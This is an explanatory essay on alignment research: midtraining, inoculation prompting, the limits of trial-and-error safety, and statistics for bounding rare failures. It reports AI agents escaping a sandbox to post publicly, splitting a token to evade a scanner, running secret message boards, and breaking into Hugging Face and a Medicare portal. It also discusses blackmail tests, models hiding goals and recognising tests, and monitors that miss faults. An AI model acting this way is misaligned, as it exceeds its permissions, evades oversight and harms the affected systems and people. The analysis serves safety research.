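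OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on stories and articles about AIs behaving well with one trained on similar documents about AIs behaving badly. If such documents work by giving the model good examples, bad examples should make its behaviour worse. That happened on multiple-choice questions close to the training data. But on most conversational tests the two models scored about the same, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the models, or may have made them better at recognising tests. In the blackmail test, the good examples produced better behaviour than the bad ones, as Anthropic's account predicts. The experiment used different documents from Anthropic's and no safety training, so it doesn't refute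 that account.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which the effect fails. They invented a shipping world in which an AI dispatcher could follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining on the charter and 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer, the model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time when the two differed. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones favouring the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

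Midtraining was also much less effective for rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%, and the gain was smaller when the documents described those rules without worked examples. This weakens the hope that a model taught the principles will work out the rest for itself. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in simple invented settings, and they expect AI companies to have better training recipes than the public ones used in the study.

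The effect may also wear off. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of teaching values through documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. But Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet shown which difference between the experiments explains the opposite results.

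### Inoculation prompting

The explanation for another method is more precise, and so easier to test. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) wanted models to learn one trait from a dataset without picking up another. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

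They did the same with the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. When each training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but became far less misaligned elsewhere.

The proposed mechanism is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. If the model gives the next token in the training data a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and training pushes up that token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$. If a Spanish opening has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05.

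If this explanation is right, only an instruction that describes the trait should work. Tan and colleagues compared four instructions for insecure code. The two that described malice or faulty code reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention the faults had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string.

A more demanding prediction is that any phrase should work once the model associates it with the trait. Researchers taught the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then used "You are Alice." or "You are Bob." as the instruction. The Bob instruction worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The Alice instruction had an effect in the right direction, but a much weaker one than asking for capitals. The prediction held only in part, and nobody has explained the difference.

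Kutasov and colleagues remark in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on well-behaved replies lowers misalignment more when the prompt tells the model to stop at nothing. This fits the same mechanism, since good behaviour is more surprising after such an instruction and training should therefore push the model harder towards it.

The mechanism doesn't easily explain why the unwanted behaviour comes back. Tan and colleagues noticed that a short instruction about the model's code could still make it broadly misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could also do this, though they didn't have this effect on the original model.

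They also trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it claim to be Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in a special format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs, but using it at test time raised the rate to almost 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back, at rates that varied widely between runs.

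If inoculation had only stopped the model from learning the trait, the instruction shouldn't have made the behaviour more common than it was without inoculation. At least part of the effect must come from the model learning the trait and tying it to a cue. The two mechanisms are compatible, and Tan and colleagues had raised the second as a possibility. But the mechanisms have very different implications for safety, because someone can still trigger a trait that is tied to a cue.

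This has to be reconciled with a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. In that study the model generated its own training replies and reasoned before answering, so Dubiński and colleagues tested each of these features separately. With the training instruction present at test time, GPT-4.1 was misaligned in 11.6% of answers after training on its own replies, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Both changes reduced misalignment, but neither eliminated it. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much misalignment remains after full reinforcement learning.

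Later work supports the idea of a cue. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers replaced an ordinary instruction with an invented token. Related words such as "sandbox" and "simulation" still raised misalignment, and an instruction that negated the original often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to bring a behaviour back put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. An inoculated model's behaviour without an instruction reveals little about its behaviour with one, so developers can use this similarity to choose which prompts to test before release.

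## Deciding whether trial and error can be relied on

Trial and error, or iterative design, means building something, observing what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating. A developer who can keep finding and fixing problems this way may not need to know why a method works. Anthropic, for example, sharply reduced its models' blackmail in tests before it could say with confidence what had caused the behavior. Trial and error produced most of what AI systems can do today, but under conditions that may not hold for safety.

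### Why trial and error built capabilities

AI researchers once hoped to develop a theory of how minds work. They didn't succeed, and the field turned to training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recounts in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023).

Researchers settled on the current approach largely by trial and error. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope lists alternatives such as networks that edit their own weights, network designs produced by simulated evolution, and learning rules copied from biology. Most of them don't work very well. Theory was sometimes a poor guide. Classical statistical learning theory wrongly suggested that networks with very many parameters would memorise their training data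 and fail on anything new.

For trial and error to work, people have to see failures soon and survive them. They also have to trace a failure to its cause well enough to know what to change, and recognise when they have reached the goal.

| Condition | Building capabilities | Making systems safe |
|---|---|---|
| People see failures | A program crashes or a score falls | Raters may overlook a failure, or a model may hide it |
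| They see them soon | Most experiments take hours or weeks | Some harms take years to appear |
| They survive them | A failed training run wastes money | A failure by a very powerful system might be permanent |
| They can find a cause | Researchers change one thing and run the test again | Researchers often disagree about what a failure shows |
| They recognise success | A Go program wins its games | Good behaviour may have the wrong cause |

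Trial and error is unusually easy in machine learning. Pope points out that researchers can double the size of a model, change nothing else, and usually get something that works, whereas a rocket with randomly doubled fuel tanks would explode. Researchers can also keep any change that improves the score without finding the underlying reason it helps.

Pope is optimistic about alignment, but accepts that it lacks such clear signals. Someone who breaks a security system can show that it's broken, whereas everyone disagrees about what a published alignment result means. One of his examples is "optimisation demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a training process to keep themselves going. Someone built a very artificial case with 16 dimensions in which training did produce one. About two and a half years later, someone else raised the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very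 different results, which weakly suggested that the problem shrinks in larger systems. People disagreed about what this meant too. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) also describes safety as harder to measure than an ability such as solving maths problems, and therefore harder to optimise.

There are exceptions on both sides. Google DeepMind could train AlphaGo Zero without any human games because a computer can play Go against itself and score every game exactly, but nobody can score scientific research that way. Some safety problems, such as a chatbot refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meet every condition. The user notices at once, nobody gets hurt, and the developer can easily check whether a fix worked.

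### Failures that nobody notices

John Wentworth describes a software executive who worries about bugs and pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make their programs fail silently. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have the same problems as before, and probably more over time, because nobody can fix problems they can't see.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that RLHF also hides problems. Raters reward whatever looks good to them, so training fixes some real faults but also favours faults that people systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceptive. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because he knows of no other alignment strategy that makes problems less visible. He thinks a likely way for an AI company to fail is to see a problem in advance, train until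 it is no longer noticeable, and never address the cause.

The obvious objection is that trial and error doesn't simply work or fail. Suppose a model has 80 faults that raters would notice and 20 that they would miss. RLHF removes 76 of the noticeable faults, but the model also learns five new ways to be wrong while looking right. It now has 29 faults instead of 100, and raters would notice only four of them. If each overlooked fault does $h$ times as much harm as a noticeable one, the total harm changes from

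$$80 + 20h \quad\text{to}\quad 4 + 25h$$

This is an improvement as long as $h$ is below about 15. So RLHF can make a model much safer while making its remaining faults much harder to find. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad those faults are.

Wentworth has replied that research on RLHF would rarely change the outcome anyway, because customers complain about the problems they notice and companies fix them without help from alignment researchers. That may be true of obvious faults, but his argument assumes, without much evidence, that there are few problems of moderate difficulty, where an early start on research would help.

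This danger has arisen in practice at Anthropic, and developers can sometimes catch it. When Anthropic trained Claude on refusals in situations like the blackmail test, the test score improved, but separate audits found no reduction in misalignment. The executive's dashboard failed in a similar way, except that Anthropic had a second measure and noticed the problem.

A second measure doesn't help if nobody knows what to measure. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for their garage. It works perfectly and they share the plans, but they never thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power wouldn't reveal this. An AI could volunteer the warning, but the person might not be able to check it. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser says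 the powder will explode and another says it's part of a ritual for seeing distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right.

Other failures become visible only after years. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but it also harmed people's minds. No laboratory test would have revealed this harm, which became clear only after decades of widespread use. Countries eventually got rid of leaded petrol, so trial and error worked, but very slowly and after great harm. An AI system that subtly worsened people's judgement might be harder to get rid of, since people would need that judgement to notice the problem.

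### Goals that are hard to measure

Wentworth also quotes Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC. In Christiano's example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see what works. But trial and error can't be used to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether his choice will help create the kind of society he wants. Similarly, Christiano argues, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

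Christiano expects people to manage for a while by improving their proxies. He worries that the job will eventually become too complex for human reasoning, and that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

A common reply is that people can judge many things they couldn't produce themselves. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. The sycophantic GPT-4o update gives this some support, because people recognised the flattery within days. But that flattery was blatant, and a slight increase might have lasted much longer, particularly since people tend to enjoy being flattered.

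Leike has since written, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose results are difficult to judge, and made little progress. So Christiano seems right that simple trial and error can't achieve some goals, but which goals those are depends on how well people can judge results, and better tools could bring more of them within reach.

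### Failures that nobody could undo

MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make the most severe argument against relying on trial and error. They accept that people could probably learn to align AI with unlimited attempts. But they argue that once a system is powerful enough to take control from humanity, a failure could kill everyone, so developers have to succeed on their first attempt with such a system.

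Testing weaker systems doesn't remove the problem. Soares imagines a country that wants to make Bob its dictator and first tests him as pretend dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up or take the job away. Once he commands the army, he has options he never had in the test. Likewise, an AI that really could seize power would be in a situation no test had reproduced. Researchers could try to simulate it, but they would need a theory of the AI's mind to know whether the simulation was close enough.

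Soares doesn't expect a theory to work the first time either. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions for a long time but would still fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

Pope rejects comparisons between AI and fields such as rocketry or computer security. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. But training doesn't adapt to defeat the developer, so a method that produces good values 99% of the time is close to a solution. Pope accepts that a bad enough alignment failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI itself. Pope also points out that Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, couldn't have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day.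 That is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's intuitions, but Goodfellow would have lost only an evening's work if the image generator had failed.

Others think there won't be a single critical attempt. OpenAI used to imagine general AI arriving as a sudden leap, and initially withheld its 2019 model GPT-2 partly for that reason. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It calls this iterative deployment, though it says lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

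MIRI argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. Fortune (2025) reported a related complaint from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who thought OpenAI's statement leaned towards releasing a system unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

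Steady progress would help, but it doesn't guarantee a warning. Even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, one of them will be the first that could succeed in taking control. Developers get a warning only if earlier models try and fail. Earlier models would provide that warning if they misjudged their chances or didn't think about them, but not if they waited until they could win.

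A comment under Soares's essay uses the history of flight to defend incremental work. The Wright brothers started from published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own by testing gliders. They solved the problem of steering only after they had a glider good enough to steer. Their work is a good example of how building something can teach people what theory got wrong. But an AI might hide its failures or resist being replaced, whereas everyone can see a glider crash, and a failed glider can't stop people from building the next one.

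In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers stories instead of evidence. They identify a real weakness. If someone predicts that everything will look fine until it is too late, the absence of problems so far can't count as evidence for their view, and we should ask what else it predicts. But it can't count as evidence against their view either, so the prediction could be true even though it is hard to test.

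### What today's well-behaved models show

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has a version of the worry with more specific predictions. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and he would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away problems they can easily detect. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he argues that developers have faced only the easy versions of the hard problems.

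At present, people can read what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable, which gives developers a reliable answer to check their methods against. They would lose that if a system's actions were too complex for people to understand. The misaligned behaviour found so far has also been easy to detect, because models have written down their bad reasoning and shown the behaviour in made-up scenarios, but more capable models may hide it better.

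Hubinger worries most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering resources and influence. Enough such training might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, which would behave well in training to protect those goals. Its outcomes would look good, so training wouldn't correct it. At the start of 2024, he gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem. He put the chance that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model at 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5% because larger models haven't shown such misalignment. He can therefore use evidence from today's models to revise his estimates for some threats, but not for the one he takes most seriously.

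Leike agrees that developers are still working in "easy mode", but is much more hopeful. Early 2025 models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated and lied so much that he wrote a worried internal memo. Over the next six months or so, measured misalignment fell substantially, and simple changes to the training data were very effective. He adds that developers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, and only need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest. Humans could still check that model's work, and developers could build up to it in small steps.

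This is a reasonable plan, but the evidence for it is weaker than it was when Leike wrote. He relied mainly on automated audits to measure the improvement, and Anthropic later said that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe its models' misalignment was. A comment on his post also argues that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with nobody independent to notice.

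The best reply to Hubinger may be his own proposal to provoke the hard problems early. Researchers can create a model organism, a model they have deliberately given a fault, and test remedies on it. Because they know the fault, they can tell whether a remedy worked. He credits this kind of research with lessons about inoculation prompting and wants to use it next on long-term goals.

Hubinger expects that developers will eventually have to rely on a training process whose results they can't reliably check. Their best evidence would then come from trying the process on model organisms. Soares's objection applies here too, because a planted fault may differ from one that arises naturally. Model organisms let researchers make many more attempts, but researchers still have to show that a model organism works the same way as the real system.

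### How soon people noticed the failures of 2026

The newsletter Import AI (15 June 2026) judged that surprising failures of AI systems in real-world use were broadly fine for now, because the industry had learned to monitor and work on them. It called for better alignment before AI systems start building their successors. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) had taken a similar view in March, arguing that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

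OpenAI's experience with a model built for long tasks supports the hopeful part of this. In limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. In one case, researchers told it to post a result only on the messaging service Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and posted the result publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions suggested. In another case, it split up a password-like token to get it past a scanner and told the user it was doing so.

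OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, and everything they missed was minor. But OpenAI couldn't take back what the model had already published. Although it quickly closed the GitHub post, other people had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This leak was harmless, but OpenAI would have found it just as hard to take back a leaked weapon design.

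OpenAI took much longer to notice other cases.

| Case | Began | When OpenAI noticed | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a secret message board and later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | 12 May | One team saw signs in late May; a security alert followed on 19 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July |
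| An agent got into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| Agents exchanged messages on a German wiki | By June | No public date | Moderators saw it in June, and outside researchers publicised it in September |

In the Hugging Face case, 68 days passed between the first message and the alert. OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents earlier, when their activity caused an outage on 4 July. Its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' message board. But the people leading the response didn't know about the board or what it meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests without having found the underlying cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had set up a new board by 8 July, and the break-in followed within days.

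OpenAI found the Medicare case only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review older activity. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had reached public and non-public files. The government learned of it 84 days after the access, through an email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

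Moderators of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent then posted directions to a backup page. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI. The outside researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. A second Fortune article (2026) described further traces from May to July, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

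These cases support the defenders of trial and error in one important respect. The agents acted before they could be sure of success, left records and got caught, and OpenAI used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Most of the delay came from people not looking at the evidence or not passing it on, rather than from training having made the fault invisible. Better monitoring and communication could reduce that kind of delay.

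But the cases undermine the claim that the industry had learned to monitor its systems. The message board was already a month old when Import AI published its judgement. OpenAI published its encouraging account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The account may well have been right about that model, since the break-in came from separate tests with weaker safeguards. Still, trial and error was failing elsewhere in the company, and there may be other failures that nobody has found.

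### Which failures the argument covers

Despite the case against trial and error, developers can use it for ordinary misbehaviour by chatbots and agents, as long as someone is watching and can stop the system in time. The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers should allow for weeks of delay and limit what a system can do during that time.

Hidden and slow failures need more than another round of fixes. For hidden failures, a developer can keep some tests out of training, so that better results on them are still evidence of a better system. For slow ones, a developer can follow the system's effects long after release. If nobody can judge the results of a task, more attempts won't help until people find a better way to judge them. If a failure would be irreversible, developers need good reason to trust the system before the first attempt. Thousands of successes in recoverable situations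 aren't enough unless developers have some reason to think the system would behave the same way when a failure couldn't be reversed. That reason has to come from understanding the system, or from limits on its power that don't depend on its good behaviour.

None of this shows that the necessary understanding is within reach. Soares doubts that it is, so he would rather stop building such systems than bet on a new theory.

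Developers can rely on trial and error for some uses of a model but not for others. When a model answers questions about Linux, its developer can fix mistakes as users report them. But if the same model designs the training for its successor, a mistake might be subtle, take months to appear and be present in every later model by the time anyone finds it.

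## Calculating what testing alone can establish

When a failure would be irreversible, a developer has to decide whether to trust a system that has never failed. The main evidence may be a long run of tests without a failure. A short calculation shows how low a failure rate such a run can establish.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability $p$, whatever happened on the other uses. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ makes a clean run unlikely, so after seeing one we can reject any value of $p$ that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

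$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure in the tests raises the 95% bound to about $4.7/n$.

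After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the system ten million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that it is. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of real use.

### Software that must almost never fail

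Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), even a system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

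By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar answer by another route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Judging from testing alone, a system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again before it fails. An even chance of another billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

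*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Observing even one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing the faults found during testing doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to start by finding the faults that cause errors most often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused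 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers also hoped to combine several programs written by separate teams and have them vote. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about one input in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Assuming independence is an easy mistake to make with AI too. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one case in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million tasks only if the monitor's miss rate is no higher for the cases that actually occur.

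AI developers have one advantage, because they can test thousands of copies of a chatbot at once and each test may take only seconds. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that faster computers had made very long tests feasible for ordinary software too, but said that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the testing equipment is trustworthy and can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

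### What the bound assumes

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they cover the same situations as real use, that the system doesn't change, and that someone recognises every failure.

If a developer writes 30 requests and sends each one 100 times to a model that always gives the same answer to the same request, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 30. The bound is then about 10%, not 0.1%.

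Small differences between test and use can matter a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. When they always took the most likely next token, as many evaluations do, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they picked tokens with some randomness, as chatbots in real use usually do, and drew 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

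The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a question is worded. Asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the same model had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues then had another model reword the question in 25 ways, none meant as a trick. The riskiest of the 25 had a 28% chance of getting a harmful answer, and some users will happen on a wording like it.

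When graders miss a failure, they record the test as clean. If they notice only a share $d$ of failures, the bound on the failure rate becomes $3/(dn)$. If they miss half, for example, 3,000 apparently clean tests give a bound of 0.2%. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, the tests give no bound on how often it occurs.

Changing the system can make earlier tests irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair could do. Strictly, the count of clean tests goes back to zero after each change, unless the developer has other reasons to think the change did no damage.

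### Why a larger number of tests doesn't help

Running more tests lowers the bound only if the assumptions hold. Suppose a share $s$ of real uses are of a kind that the tests left out. If the failure rate is $p$ in the tested situations and $q$ in the others, the overall rate is

$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

The tests limit $p$ but not $q$, which could be as high as 1. If 1% of uses are of an untested kind, the bound can't fall below 1%, or 100,000 failures a day in the example, even after three billion clean tests.

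A model that recognises tests is an extreme case of this distribution shift. If it recognised every test and never misclassified real use as a test, $s$ would be 100%, and a clean record would only show how it behaves when it detects a test.

A more capable successor is a new system that the developer has not yet tested, and its failure rate may be higher or lower than the old model's. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several OpenAI models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9. Nobody could have predicted the direction of either change from GPT-5.2's rates alone.

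### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A developer can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows a power law:

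$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The researchers estimated $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in a test, then used the formula to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though a test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing.

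Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, mostly with queries about making dangerous substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time.

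Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of information. There, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts.

The formula makes predictions without describing a mechanism. It comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, and would have the same form if it were used to predict floods. Jones and colleagues call it a scaling law. Better-known scaling laws relate a model's average error in predicting text to its size and the amount of training. Developers plan large training runs around those laws without knowing exactly why they hold, but a smooth fall in average error doesn't show how often the model will deceive a user.

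The forecasts also depend on the new queries resembling the old ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift, and their larger query sets were at most 1,000 times the size of their test sets. Going from 1,000 test queries to ten million uses a day would be a 10,000-fold increase.

### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

Williams and colleagues went further by predicting how a new model would behave in real use and then comparing the predictions with its actual behaviour. They took conversations that users had with the previous model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra used the same idea.

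The table compares some forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates measured later, per 100,000 replies. The researchers improved their method after the model's release, but finalized the main forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
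| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Across three releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. But its estimates of GPT-5.4's rates of disallowed content were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

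The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 itself and compared the results with its real record. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without them, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

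Williams and colleagues also measured the effect of using less suitable conversations. When they used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is a useful measurement of the effect of distribution shift, but the shift was mild, since people were still chatting with a chatbot. They warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

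Testing is likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Even after GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 replies could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, or nearly 300 in ten million. That figure assumes the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times.

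### Accelerated testing

Engineers often can't wait for a product to fail either, so they test it under harsher conditions. Heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that wear out electronic parts, and the Arrhenius equation gives the factor by which it does so:

$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

Here the temperatures are in kelvin, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and $E$ is the energy needed to start the reaction. If $E$ is 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value, a part at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C. A 1,000-hour test at 125°C therefore simulates almost nine years of use at 55°C.

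The conversion is justified because engineers know what causes the failure and how heat affects it. If the part fails at 125°C because its casing melts, the equation doesn't apply. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks anything comparable to heat. Software fails when particular, unobvious combinations of events occur, not because some identifiable stress is too high.

Language models can be stress-tested, but nobody knows how to convert the results into a failure rate in real use. OpenAI keeps sets of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues examined 13 large changes, and results on the difficult prompts moved in the same direction as the rate in real use in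 only seven of them. The prompts can still reveal faults to fix, but a score on them is a poor guide to how often users will meet those faults.

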